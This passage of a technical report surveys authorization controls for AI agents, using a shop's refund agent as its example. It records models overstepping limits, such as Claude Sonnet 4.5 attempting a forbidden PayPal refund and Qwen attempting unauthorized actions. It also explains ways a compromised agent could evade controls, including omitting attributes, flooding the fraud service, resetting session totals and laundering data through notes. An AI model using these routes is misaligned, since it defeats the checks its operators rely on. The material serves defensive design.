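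Even those tools can fail to detect that the ceiling is missing. In the shop's policy, `context.agent` is a reference to a separate record about the agent. If the gateway sends the reference but not the record, the request can match the schema and still cause an error. Cedar's developers have proved that valid policies avoid most errors on requests that match the schema, but missing records are an exception.

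### XACML, Rego and Cerbos

XACML lets the policy writer choose how to treat a missing value. If `MustBePresent` is false, a missing flag produces an empty bag, so a rule that looks for "flagged" finds no match and the refund goes ahead. If `MustBePresent` is true, the rule returns "Indeterminate". OASIS writes this result as Indeterminate{D} if the rule could have denied the request and Indeterminate{P} if it could have permitted it.

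The combining algorithm then determines whether the missing flag matters. Deny-overrides won't return a permit while a possible denial is unresolved, so a deny-biased enforcement point refuses the refund. Permit-unless-deny returns a permit unless there is an actual denial, so it permits the refund despite the error.

An XACML decision point can list the attributes it still needs, and the enforcement point may add them and resubmit the request. The shop's gateway should get the flag from the fraud service. If it passed the list to the model instead, the model could write "not flagged" and so forge a value it could otherwise only hide.

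In Rego, a missing input value is "undefined", and a rule that needs it usually produces no result. This can remove a denial even when the missing value is unrelated to the reason for denying access. Open Policy Agent's documentation gives the example of a rule that rejects users in the wrong location and includes their username in the error message. If the username is missing and the rule builds the message with `sprintf`, the rule returns no denial. Open Policy Agent recommends building the message another way, which prints "undefined" in place of the name.

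Rego's `default` keyword supplies a value when a rule has no result. Open Policy Agent's *Rego Keyword Examples* uses it to make `allow` false when an input field is missing. This doesn't restore a denial lost because an attribute is missing, but the shop could define its own value, `flagged`, that defaults to true. Policy writers also have to be careful with negation, because `not input.flagged` and `input.flagged == false` give the same result when the flag is true or false, but only `not input.flagged` succeeds when it is missing.

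Cerbos, another policy engine, has treated an error, such as a reference to a missing attribute, as false even in a rule meant to deny access (Cerbos, 2026). In July 2026, it announced that the next version would treat such a rule as a denial, but when that version appeared in August, this strict mode was optional and off by default. Olivier (2026), in *Cerbos PDP v0.55.0*, warns that without it, "a broken expression quietly widens access". Strict mode denies only the actions that depend on the failed expression, and Olivier advises running existing tests in strict mode before switching it on.

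The table shows what happens to the $120 refund when the flag is missing and everything else is in order. The Rego rows assume that the policy permits a refund if no rule denies it.

| Engine and setting | Fraud rule | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar, no `has` test | Skipped, with an error report | Permitted |
| Cedar, `has` inside `when` | Doesn't match | Permitted |
| Cedar, `has` inside `unless` | Matches | Denied |
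| XACML, `MustBePresent` false | Doesn't apply | Permitted |
| XACML, `MustBePresent` true, deny-overrides | Indeterminate | Denied by a deny-biased enforcement point |
| XACML, `MustBePresent` true, permit-unless-deny | Indeterminate | Permitted |
| Rego, ordinary deny rule | No result | Permitted |
| Rego, flag defaults to true | Denies | Denied |
| Cerbos, default mode | Counts as false | Permitted |
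| Cerbos, strict mode | Error denies the action | Denied |

### Considering what the missing value could be

Crampton and Morisset propose a more general solution. When it's unclear whether a rule applies, the system should evaluate the request both as if the rule applies and as if it doesn't, and permit the request only if every result is a permit. Without the flag, the fraud rule might or might not apply, so the possible decisions are {permit, deny} and the shop refuses the refund.

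A test for missing attributes works if each source returns either all the values of an attribute or none. It can fail under partial hiding, when a source returns only some of the values. Suppose an account has two labels, "loyalty member" and "fraud review", and the account service returns only the first. The labels attribute is present, so the test passes even though "fraud review" is missing.

Crampton and Morisset prove that some policies remain safe when an attribute is missing. Roughly, these policies grant access only because of values that are present, join their conditions with "and", and deny by default. Griesmayer and Morisset illustrate the difference with nationality. A policy that denies Austrians and admits everyone else wrongly admits someone with French and Austrian citizenship who hides the Austrian one. A policy that admits only French citizens is safe, because no one can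 gain entry by hiding a nationality. The shop could likewise require a "fraud check passed" label for refunds instead of refusing them to accounts with a "fraud review" label.

Extended evaluation deals with partial hiding without rewriting the policy. It considers every request that could result from adding values to the one received:

E(q) = { P(r) : q ⊆ r and r is possible }

The shop would permit a refund only if E(q) = {permit}. For the account with one visible label, one possible request also contains "fraud review", so E(q) includes a denial and the shop would not permit the refund.

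The number of possible requests grows exponentially. If a policy depends on nationality and there are 206 countries, a request that names one nationality has 2²⁰⁵ possible completions. A faster version avoids checking them one at a time by converting the policy in advance into decision diagrams, which are compact graphs of yes-or-no questions. In tests on three policies with between 12 and 298 rules, building the diagrams took less than four seconds in every case. Each later decision needs only one pass through the diagrams.

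The method also needs constraints that rule out impossible combinations, such as an account that is both flagged and not flagged. Without them, it returned a possible denial for every request under an online shop's purchasing policy, so a rule that required certainty would have permitted nothing. The shop therefore has to record which answers are complete. If the fraud service has returned the full list of labels, the method shouldn't consider any others.

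The same researchers measured how often each attribute value changes a decision. In one policy for a web service, they found that hiding attacks were impossible as long as nobody could hide the type of object requested. The refund shop could use the same analysis to decide which attribute sources most need protection.

### Proving that a policy resists hiding

Griesmayer and Morisset built a tool, ATRAP, that checks a policy before anyone uses it. ATRAP first searches for a request that the policy would deny when complete but permit with an attribute value removed. If it finds none, it tries to construct a formal proof that none exists, which a separate program, Isabelle, checks.

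ATRAP makes the search smaller by treating all values that the policy doesn't mention as one value, and by removing only one value at a time. Removing one at a time is enough because if hiding several values gains access, one of those removals must change the decision to a permit. With k values to consider, checking single removals takes at most 2ᵏ × k comparisons instead of 2ᵏ × 2ᵏ. For ten values, that is 10,240 instead of about a million.

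Of 300 randomly generated policies, 252 were resistant. In a separate test, ATRAP proved resistance for all 957 resistant policies in the smallest size group but for only 503 of 861 in the largest group reported. Real policies aren't random, so these figures don't show how many real ones are vulnerable. ATRAP also can't compare numbers directly, which Rule 1 requires. The shop could have trusted code calculate "within the limit" first, but the proof wouldn't cover that code.

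### How agents lose attributes

A language model decides which optional arguments to include in a tool call. Suppose the refund tool pays back the whole order if the amount is missing. The shop permits support staff to use the tool and relies on a `forbid` policy to stop refunds above $150. If the model leaves out the amount for a $900 order, Cedar skips the `forbid` policy and the tool refunds the full $900. An attacker could encourage the model to omit the amount, but the model might also omit it just because it is optional.

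The shop could make the amount a required argument, but a model that doesn't know the amount might then guess. It is safer for the gateway to look up the order and fill in the tool's default of $900 before Cedar evaluates the call. The fraud flag shouldn't be an argument.

Agents can also drop information when they pass work to each other. If the payments agent doesn't forward the task record's number, the gateway may have no record to check. Partial hiding can also occur, as when an XACML request includes the payments agent's ceiling but not the support agent's. `MustBePresent` doesn't catch this, because one value is present. The authorization server could prevent this by putting a single combined ceiling in the payments agent's token, and the policy could deny any request without that ceiling.

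An attribute can also be missing because the service that supplies it is slow. If the fraud service doesn't answer in time and the gateway omits the flag, the restriction that depends on the flag no longer applies. A compromised agent might cause such an outage by sending thousands of calls, which would let it hide an attribute it can't change.

Some software already denies access when a particular fact is missing. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes a component that checks an agent's tool calls with Cedar. According to Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies*, the component blocks every tool if it can't identify the user. It also explains each denial to the agent, which could lead a model to invent a missing value, so the gateway still has to control where values come from.

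A model can also avoid a review by not reporting its own uncertainty. Under the no-widening rule, this omission can't lead to a refund that the server's own facts don't justify.

### Remedies and the work they block

Every remedy that denies incomplete requests will also stop some legitimate refunds.

| Remedy | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|
| Count a missing flag as a flag | Refunds to guests who have no account record |
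| Require a "fraud check passed" label | Refunds to customers nobody has checked yet |
| Refuse a permit if a `forbid` policy failed | All refunds covered by a rule with a mistake in it |
| Reject requests that don't match the schema | Calls from agents that don't yet send a newly required field |
| Have the gateway fetch every fact itself | Refunds that need a service that is down |

The shop can reduce these problems by having its sources return explicit values. If the fraud service returns "not flagged" for guests, the gateway can distinguish them from customers whose status it failed to get. During a short outage, the gateway could use a value saved within the past hour. It could then keep processing most refunds, but it would miss any account flagged after the value was saved.

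For a longer outage, the shop could send refunds over $30 to a person for review and let the agent issue the rest without the flag. This exception deliberately breaks monotonicity, because a flagged customer could get $30 that the policy would have denied if the request had included the flag. The shop would have to limit the number of such refunds, or an attacker could collect a large sum $30 at a time.

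## Rules that depend on what the agent has already done

A limit on the number of $30 refunds during an outage depends on how many the agent has already issued, and a request for one more contains no record of them. The shop might want other rules that also depend on the past:

- The agent must obtain a manager's approval before refunding more than the order's value.
- The agent's refunds to one customer may not exceed $300 in a day.
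- After reading a customer's fraud file, the agent may not email anyone outside the company.

A policy may forbid an agent to send an email after reading a certain file. Each action can be acceptable alone, so a rule applied to each request separately can't enforce this restriction.

A one-request rule can take past actions into account if the server summarizes them in an attribute. The shop's Cedar policy already does this with `refunds_made`, a count in the task record. Something outside Cedar has to update the count, and the timing of the update matters.

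### Attributes that change with use

Park and Sandhu's *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004) proposed "usage control", which extends access control to cover what happens during and after access. The paper distinguishes immutable attributes, which only an administrator can change, from mutable ones, which change as a result of access. Maya's role is immutable in this sense, while the amount left in a daily refund budget is mutable.

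A system can update a mutable attribute before, during or after an access. For example, a music library that charges $1 an hour can add up a member's listening time as each track ends. If the member has prepaid, the library has to deduct credit while the music plays, or the member could overspend.

Usage control also allows "ongoing authorization", in which the system keeps checking the permission during the access and stops the access if someone revokes it. This matters little for a refund, which takes a moment, but it could stop an agent halfway through a ten-minute export of the customer list.

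Park and Sandhu leave open how a system should enforce the updates. This is a large gap because, as *Specifying a Usage Control System* points out, changing values and simultaneous requests make correct behavior much harder to define than it is for XACML. For example, if the shop deducts each refund from the budget only after paying it, a second request can arrive before the deduction.

### Dogwood's event history

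Dogwood, which AWS released as open source in August 2026, adds conditions about past events to Cedar. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains how it works:

1. The system records each tool call and its outcome as events, including the arguments and who made the request.
2. When a new request arrives, Dogwood evaluates the policy's `when temporal` condition against these events and writes the result into a field of Cedar's context.
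3. Cedar evaluates the policy as usual, using that field.

Cedar therefore still considers only one request, and Dogwood computes the mutable attribute. Four operators cover the common cases:

| Operator | What it finds | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| `formerly` | Whether an event happened within a period | Did the agent look up an approval in the past hour? |
| `count_within` | The number of events | How many refunds has it issued today? |
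| `count_distinct_within` | The number of different values | How many different customers received them? |
| `sum_within` | A total | How much did it refund? |

AWS's AgentCore gateway uses slightly different syntax for these and adds `since`, which tests whether a condition has held since an earlier event. In an example from AWS's *Temporal policies*, an agent may sell shares only if an approval tool has approved the same stock and the same number of shares within the past hour. A version for refunds above the order's value might be:

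```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<shop gateway>")
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h
    AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool___get_approval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.order:   context.input.order,
      output.amount: context.input.amount
    }
};
```

This rule requires the refund to equal the sum that `get_approval` returned for the same order, so the model can't satisfy it by copying a false approval from an email. `get_approval` must read only sums that managers entered. Another policy must also permit the call to `get_approval`, because the gateway records responses only for calls it allowed.

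The approval stays valid for an hour, so the agent could refund $140 twice. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* shows how to limit an approval to one use by permitting a transfer only if no other transfer has completed `since` the latest approval. But the "approval" in that example is a balance lookup. If the shop treated `get_approval` the same way, the agent could renew an approval by looking it up again. The order database should instead mark each approval as used.

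### Three transfers at once

AgentCore records a `request` event when it permits a call, a `response` when the tool succeeds, and an `error` when a policy denies the call or the tool fails. A spending cap can fail if the policy relies on the wrong kind of event. In an example from AWS that InfoQ recounts, an agent with a $5,000 cap sends three $2,000 transfers at once, before any of them completes.

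| Transfer | Total of completed transfers | Rule that sums responses | Total of requests, including this one | Rule that sums requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $0 | Permit | $2,000 | Permit |
| Second | $0 | Permit | $4,000 | Permit |
| Third | $0 | Permit | $6,000 | Deny |

The rule that sums responses lets $6,000 through. In Park and Sandhu's terms, it updates the total after the access, while the other rule updates it before. Agents often make several calls in parallel, so this could happen without an attacker.

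Summing requests has a smaller drawback. A transfer that the gateway permits but the bank rejects still counts, so the agent may reach its cap after moving less money than the cap allows.

Some rules need to check responses rather than requests, though. If a rule that forbids a refund within a minute of the last one checked requests, it would forbid every refund, because the current request would match. The one-time approval rule checks responses for the same reason, so two refunds sent together could both rely on one approval. The shop could prevent this with a second rule that counts requests and forbids more than one.

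### What a history costs

An event missing from the log can have the same effect as a missing fraud flag. If a refund is missing, for example, the total is too low and a `forbid` policy may not match. Dogwood's developers therefore tell operators to authenticate events, use trusted timestamps, store the log durably, and keep each customer organization's history separate. The log also needs a retention policy, because tool calls contain sensitive data.

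Evaluation can take longer as the log grows. AgentCore limits each temporal condition to the past 24 hours, so the shop can't use one for a monthly refund limit. It also allows at most three temporal operators in a policy and 25 temporal policies in an engine.

Temporal conditions also rule out the mathematical checks that Cedar Analysis performs on ordinary policies. AWS gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

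AgentCore's most serious security weakness is that it keeps a separate history for each session and lets the caller supply the session's identifier. An agent that has used up its $300 could start a new session with a total of zero. AWS says such a rate limit is "not a security control against a determined caller". Adding or changing a temporal policy also ends the open sessions, so even tightening a rule resets their totals.

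A trusted proxy could set the session identifier from the task record, which would stop the agent from choosing a new one. For a limit that covers all of an agent's tasks, the shop should keep the total in its own database and supply it as an attribute.

### Checking the order of calls as the model writes them

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that applies rules about the order of calls before the agent has finished writing a call. A developer might require that `find_user_id_by_email` come before `get_order_details` and that the first call return the order's owner. Agent-C translates the rules into logic, and a solver checks whether the proposed call would break any of them, given the calls so far. If it would, Agent-C makes the model try again. It can regenerate part of a call with an open-weight model, but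 has to request the whole call again from a commercial one.

Agent-C was tested on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. In one task, a customer who paid by credit card demands a refund to a PayPal account, although the shop's instructions allow refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the PayPal refund, and Agent-C blocked it.

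| Model | Rules followed, no guardrail | Rules followed, Agent-C | Tasks completed, no guardrail | Tasks completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 100% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| GPT-5 | 83.7% | 100% | 66.1% | 70.6% |

The 100% figure is mainly evidence that the software enforces its own rules. The rise in completed tasks is more informative, although the measure counts only tasks the agent completed within the rules. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may need fewer corrections.

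The rules can still be wrong. The published condition for refunds accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". It doesn't check that the card belongs to the customer, so an attacker could name someone else's card unless the refund tool checks ownership.

Agent-C also supports rules that require a later action, such as notifying the team lead after a refund. It can report an error if the agent tries to finish without sending the notice, but it can't guarantee that the agent will send it. For rules like this, the shop should have its own software send the notice.

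### Following information through copies and agents

Dogwood could enforce the fraud-file rule by forbidding outside email for 24 hours after the agent reads a fraud file. But if the agent copies part of the file into an order note, an agent in another session could email the note to the customer. The rule wouldn't apply to that email because the second session's history doesn't show that a fraud file was read.

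In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) attribute this weakness to the lack of lasting labels on resources. A policy with only a list of events can follow information through only a fixed number of steps. Their system labels each file and updates the label when an agent copies data into it. For example, an agent may upload a harmless report, but after it copies a confidential file into the report, the system blocks the same upload command. They also proved, with the proof checker Lean, that their policy keeps its guarantees over sequences of any length. Rules about history can therefore be analysed formally, even though Dogwood's cannot.

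FORGE, which Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, introduced, records events as a graph instead of a list. An arrow runs from each event to any later event that may depend on it. Policies are in Datalog, a logic language for querying data, in which `:-` means "if". The fraud-file rule might be:

```
secret(E) :- reads_fraud_file(E).
secret(E) :- depends_on(E, D), secret(D).
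deny(A)   :- outside_email(A), secret(A).
```

The second line refers to itself, so it follows a chain of any length, including one that passes through several agents. Datalog always reaches an answer on a finite set of facts. The guarantee holds only if every relevant action goes through FORGE and the graph includes every relevant influence, such as the copy in the order note.

FORGE treats everything a model writes as dependent on its entire message history. Once an agent has read the fraud file, all its later emails in that conversation count as secret, just as they would with a simple list. The graph is more precise than the list mainly when several agents work at once, because what one agent reads doesn't affect another unless information passes between them.

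Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on the AgentDojo benchmark, using agents whose prompts repeated the user's request as a basic defense:

| Added protection | Attack success | Tasks completed without attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| FORGE's graph policy | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Standard information-flow policy | About the same as FORGE's | 33.2% | 34.4% |

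The graph policy blocked far less legitimate work than the standard one, but the agent still failed about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. FORGE, by contrast, raised average task success across three models in customer-service tests without attacks, from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a retailer. Its policies checked specific business rules, and an agent that received a reason for a denial could correct its call.

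In the customer-service tests, the median check took less than a millisecond. In a small test of information-flow policies, whole tasks took 35% to 104% longer, partly because agents kept working after a denial.

### Limits that several agents share

Attenuation limits each grant but not the total, so two agents that may each buy one item can together exceed a shared limit of one. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang suggest a common record of how much remains, in which each agent reserves its share before it acts. The server has to check the remainder and make the reservation in one indivisible, or "atomic", step. Otherwise both agents could find one item left before either reserved it. For a refund limit L, the server accepts a new request only if:

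paid + reserved + requested ≤ L

The server then adds the requested amount to the reserved total. If the refund succeeds, the server moves the amount from "reserved" to "paid", and if the refund definitely fails, it releases the reservation. The agents can't exceed L between them, whatever order their requests arrive in, as long as every refund goes through this server.

After a timeout, an agent can't tell whether its request succeeded. Suppose the task allows $120 in refunds, and a payments agent requests the full amount for order 4471 but receives no reply. The payment company may already have paid. A retry is safe if it carries the original request's identifier and the company detects duplicates. But, as Zhou and Zhang point out, an agent may react to a timeout by changing its plan, and the new calls may not carry that identifier. For example, it might request two refunds of $60.

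The server should therefore keep the $120 reserved until the company confirms what happened. Both $60 requests would then exceed the limit. If the agent switched to a tool that issues store credit, the reservation would help only if the same limit covered both tools.

### Revoking permission during a task

How much Maya can prevent by cancelling depends on how far the task has gone:

| Progress when Maya cancels | What the shop can still prevent |
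|---|---|
| The agent hasn't read the customer's record | The reading |
| The agent has read the record | Further use or disclosure, if the shop controls where the data can go |
| The agent has sent the refund request | The payment, if the payment company can still stop it |
| The customer has received an email | Nothing; the shop can't recall the information |

Revocation also raises the question of which other permissions depended on the cancelled one. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show that a list of current permissions isn't enough to answer it. Consider two ways in which a payments agent could have received permission to issue refunds:

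- **One path:** the shop authorized the support agent, which authorized the payments agent.
- **Two paths:** the shop also authorized the payments agent directly.

Both agents may issue refunds in either case. If the shop revokes the support agent's permission, the payments agent should lose its own in the first case and keep it in the second. A system that recorded only who may issue refunds could not distinguish the cases.

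Choi and colleagues define what a system must remember by looking ahead. Two histories can share the same stored state only if every possible sequence of later grants, revocations and uses is valid after both or after neither. They prove that for N agents and one permission, histories that agree on who can pass authority to whom, directly or through others, may still fall into at least this many different states:

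2^(N(N−1)/2)

For ten agents, that is 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion. The proof starts with a chain in which each agent authorizes the next. An extra grant that skips ahead in the chain doesn't change anyone's current access. But if someone later revokes every other grant to the same recipient, the extra grant determines whether that recipient can still act.

This requires little storage. Without revocation, a system needs about one bit per agent for each permission. With revocation, it needs on the order of N² bits for N agents, which for 100 agents is at most about 10,000 bits, or little more than a kilobyte. Allowing each agent only one grantor at a time reduces this further but removes the backup path that kept the payments agent working.

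A server can easily keep a record of what the agent has done, but a language model's notes may not preserve it. Choi and colleagues gave models pairs of cases with the same current permissions and the same later revocation, but opposite correct answers. With the full history, GPT-5.6 got both answers right in 30 of 32 pairs. With a 256-token summary instead, it did so in none, and no model could have done better because the two summaries in each pair were identical.

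Two open-weight models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, kept their own notes of up to 1,024 tokens as events arrived. An exact record would have fit within that limit. Using their notes, Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly and Gemma answered 61. With an exact record from the server, Qwen answered 94 correctly and Gemma answered 88.

In a separate test of enforcement, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 cases. All eight took effect when the system acted on the model's decision, and none did when a gate first checked each action against the server's record.

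## Checking policies and generating them from plain language

An engineer who changes the shop's refund policy can test it on a hundred requests and still miss one that it wrongly allows or denies. Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit from AWS, checks every request that the policy's schema allows. The same kind of check can also correct a language model that drafts policies from plain English.

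### From a policy to a formula

As AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* explains, a compiler turns the policy into a logical formula, and a solver searches for values that make the formula true. Leaving out the task record, the formula for the shop's policy on agent refunds is:

allow = ((a ≤ v ∧ a ≤ u) ∨ a ≤ s) ∧ a ≤ c

Here a is the amount, v the order's value, u Maya's limit, s the sum a manager approved, and c the agent's ceiling. If no manager has approved a sum, the part with s is false. The shop can ask several questions by giving the solver different formulas:

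| Question | Formula | If the solver finds no solution |
|---|---|---|
| Can the policy ever permit a refund? | allow | It denies every refund |
| Can it ever deny one? | ¬allow | It permits every refund |
| Does a `permit` policy have any effect alongside a `forbid` policy? | permit ∧ ¬forbid | The `forbid` cancels it completely |
| Does the new version permit anything the old one didn't? | new ∧ ¬old | It permits nothing extra |

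AWS gives an example of each kind of mistake. One policy never permits anything because it requires a customer to be both Gold and Platinum, when its author meant either. Another gives a discount on orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order. A third permits Gold customers refunds under $100, but a separate policy forbids them any refund under $500.

The shop can also check its own rules, for example that the agent never exceeds its ceiling. The solver searches for values that satisfy allow ∧ a > c and finds none, because allow already requires a ≤ c. To run this check, the shop would write the ceiling as a second Cedar policy and test whether that policy permits everything the refund policy permits.

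Torlak (2026) used the proof checker Lean to prove five such analyses correct in *SymCert*. If an analysis finds no counterexample, none exists, and any counterexample it reports is a real request that breaks the rule. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and the tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications. Torlak notes that AWS runs a similar tool a billion times a day for its older cloud-permission language.

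### A narrowed exception that widens access

Suppose the shop permits refunds up to the order's value unless the fraud team has flagged the account:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"agent_refund", resource)
when   { context.amount <= resource.value }
unless { context.account_flagged };
```

An engineer changes the last line to:

```
unless { context.account_flagged && context.amount > 30 };
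```

The extra condition looks like an extra restriction, but it restricts the exception, so the policy now permits more. Let f mean that the account is flagged:

- old = a ≤ v ∧ ¬f
- new = a ≤ v ∧ ¬(f ∧ a > 30)
- new ∧ ¬old = a ≤ v ∧ f ∧ a ≤ 30

The last formula has a solution, such as a $30 refund on order 4471 for a flagged customer, so the new version allows a request that the old one denied. The reverse formula, old ∧ ¬new, has no solution, so Cedar Analysis reports the new version as "more permissive". If both formulas had solutions, it would report the versions as "incomparable", and if neither did, as "equivalent". In AWS's own example, a similar edit to a discount that excludes limited editions lets an order for 73 limited-edition items qualify.

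A comparison can also reveal lost access. In another AWS example, an engineer splits a photo-sharing rule into three and moves the test for private files into a `forbid` policy. After the change, owners can no longer see their own private photos.

The solver can't determine whether either change is a mistake. The shop might want to let flagged customers get $30 while the fraud service is down.

### What a proof leaves open

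The solver treats each attribute as an unknown that can take any value of the right type. The proof about the agent's ceiling therefore holds for any c, even if the gateway wrongly supplies $900. The solver also can't detect the mistake if an engineer takes the approved sum from the tool call, because the formula stays the same.

Torlak's proofs also assume that the data includes a record for every entity that the request or policy mentions. Torlak points out that almost any useful property would fail without this assumption. If the gateway leaves out the agent's record, the proof about the ceiling no longer applies. Such proofs are not available for policies that use Dogwood's conditions on past events.

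A policy can also be free of logical errors and still be wrong. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, give the example of a company that lets finance managers issue payments only during business hours. The invoice must also have approval, unless the manager is on the company's network. A model might write the network exception as a separate `permit` policy:

- intended = hours ∧ (approved ∨ network)
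- drafted = (hours ∧ approved) ∨ network

The draft lets a manager on the network issue payments at midnight. It is valid Cedar, permits some requests and denies others, and contains no conflict. The solver can find the midnight payment only if someone has separately stated that payments must stay within business hours. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), verifying that a policy captures what people intended is an open research problem. Palumbo and colleagues assume that the policy does so in FORGE, so their guarantee doesn't cover an unsafe action that the policy permits.

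### Drafting a policy from a sentence

AWS's AgentCore gateway can generate Cedar policies from plain English in five steps:

1. An administrator writes a rule, such as "let the user refund-agent process refunds under $500".
2. Software builds a schema from the descriptions of the gateway's tools.
3. A language model drafts the policy.
4. Cedar's validator rejects any tool or argument that isn't in the schema. Cedar Analysis then looks for policies that permit everything, deny everything, or contain impossible conditions.
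5. The model receives the errors and tries again.

These checks can't resolve an ambiguous sentence. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* warns against phrases such as "a reasonable amount" and "A or B and C". Suppose a manager writes, "Allow refunds if the customer is Platinum or the parcel is late and the amount is under $100." This could mean that the $100 limit applies to everyone, or that Platinum customers can get a refund of any size. A policy based on either meaning would pass every check in step 4. AWS's reference page, *StartPolicyGeneration*, tells users to review generated policies and try them in log-only mode first.

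The pipeline in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, from June 2026, adds a second model that checks whether the draft matches the original text. The team tested the pipeline on a synthetic 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had hand-coded checks for 23 of those rules. The pipeline generated Cedar rules from the policy's text, and a model added rules copied from the earlier researchers' server code. The team then replayed recorded agent runs through the combined rules.

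Of 49 runs with manipulative prompts and the hand-coded checks already active, the Cedar policy blocked 42, and in the other seven the agent did not try to change a record. The paper treats this as evidence that the generated policy covers more of the 88 rules. But in 300 runs of ordinary tasks, the policy also blocked 85 of the 86 in which the agent tried to change a record. A policy that forbade every change would have blocked all 86. The test measured coverage but not how much useful work an agent could still do. The paper warns that developers may switch off a policy that is too strict.

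### Valid code and correct rules

Most generated policies are now valid code, but fewer permit exactly the right requests. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a system that turns English statements into Rego. The system accepted 389 of 485 statements and produced code that compiled for 371 of them, or 95.3%. Of those 371 policies, only 82.2% passed a test that should end in a permit. 98.9% passed a test that should end in a denial, but a policy that denied everything would pass that test too.

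Prose2Policy writes its tests from the same extracted details as the policy. If it misses the phrase "for their team", both the policy and the test may omit that condition. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), a follow-up paper, lists errors that don't stop a policy from compiling. For example, "the assigned nurse" can become any nurse, and a prohibition can become a default setting instead of an active rule.

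The follow-up system produced a policy that passed every automated test for 50.3% of 372 statements, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. Much of that gap arose because the single prompt produced no code for about four-fifths of the statements. On the 77 statements where both produced code, the follow-up system passed every test for 91% and the single prompt for 74%.

AutoCedar, introduced in July 2026, sets a formal standard before a model writes the policy. Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*, describe the process:

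1. A model translates each requirement into a short Cedar condition linked to its source sentence. A reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves or rejects each condition.
2. Software combines the approved conditions into a lower bound, the requests that the policy must permit, and an upper bound, the requests that it may permit.
3. A model writes the policy, and a solver checks that lower bound ⊆ policy ⊆ upper bound.
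4. If the check fails, the model receives a counterexample and an instruction to tighten or loosen the policy. It can't change the bounds.

Vatsa and colleagues also built CedarBench, a set of 221 tasks that come with a schema and bounds. AutoCedar satisfied the bounds in all 221. On 100 of these tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 84 when it was given the bounds but only one attempt, on 94 with the solver's ordinary messages, and on all 100 with AutoCedar's full feedback. These results show that a model can satisfy formal bounds that somebody else has written.

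A second test required AutoCedar to derive the bounds from English. In 178 of 200 cases, its policy permitted exactly the same requests as an independent reference policy. When the same model wrote policies directly, it matched the reference in 132 cases. Three AutoCedar runs didn't finish, and in the other 19 cases the policy satisfied bounds that were wrong. In 17 of those, the lower bound included requests that the reference policy denies, so the policy had to grant too much access to pass the solver's check.

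The schema can also cause errors. In one example, a musician shares an unreleased album with her band. If the schema records that a user is a "band member" but not which band they belong to, members of any band can download the album. Later checks cannot detect this error because they all use the same schema.

None of these tests directly shows that a policy does what an organization wants. In the closest study, 14 people compared excerpts from AutoCedar's policies with excerpts from directly generated ones and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. The study didn't test how well people approve the individual conditions. Vatsa and colleagues describe their policies as "certified against the approved plan, not against intent itself".

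In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested whether models could write a correct policy in one attempt, without a solver's help. They counted a policy as correct if it satisfied bounds that AutoCedar had generated for the scenario. They also trained two smaller models on about 5,400 similar scenarios. These are the results on 375 new ones:

| Model | Valid Cedar | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
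| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 99.7% | 48.0% |

The low scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 may partly reflect ambiguous requirements. The same software generated the bounds for training and testing, so the trained models could learn how it interprets unclear sentences. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 did not have that training. Some of the bounds may also be wrong, as some were in AutoCedar's own test.

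After the first stage of training, the 9B model got 42.9% of the scenarios right. Letting it revise its policy using descriptions of the failed checks and counterexamples raised this to 64.0%, while telling it only that it had failed added two points. Training on 1,024 cases from a single synthetic organization helped even more, and the model then solved 243 of 256 new ones. An organization with stable tools and rules might get similar results, but it would first need about a thousand policies that it knew to be correct.

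### Who may influence the draft

The manager who knows when the shop should give refunds probably can't write Cedar, and an engineer who can may misunderstand the manager. A model can draft the policy quickly, and the solver can check that draft as thoroughly as one written by a person. The manager then confirms that the policy matches what the shop wants, because the solver can't check that.

That approval does little good if the manager doesn't understand the draft. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* warns that administrators can make a policy too permissive by mistake. The shop could therefore show the manager counterexamples as well as code, such as "This version lets a customer flagged for fraud receive $30", which is much easier to judge than a changed `unless` clause.

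*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can now write detailed policies without human review. Its system generates a new policy for each task. Even if an attacker fully controlled the agent, these policies would rule out 93% to 95% of attacks on AgentDojo, but only 62% to 85% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks. Skipping review is more reasonable for a policy that covers one task than for the shop's standing policy, where a mistake affects every refund until someone notices it.

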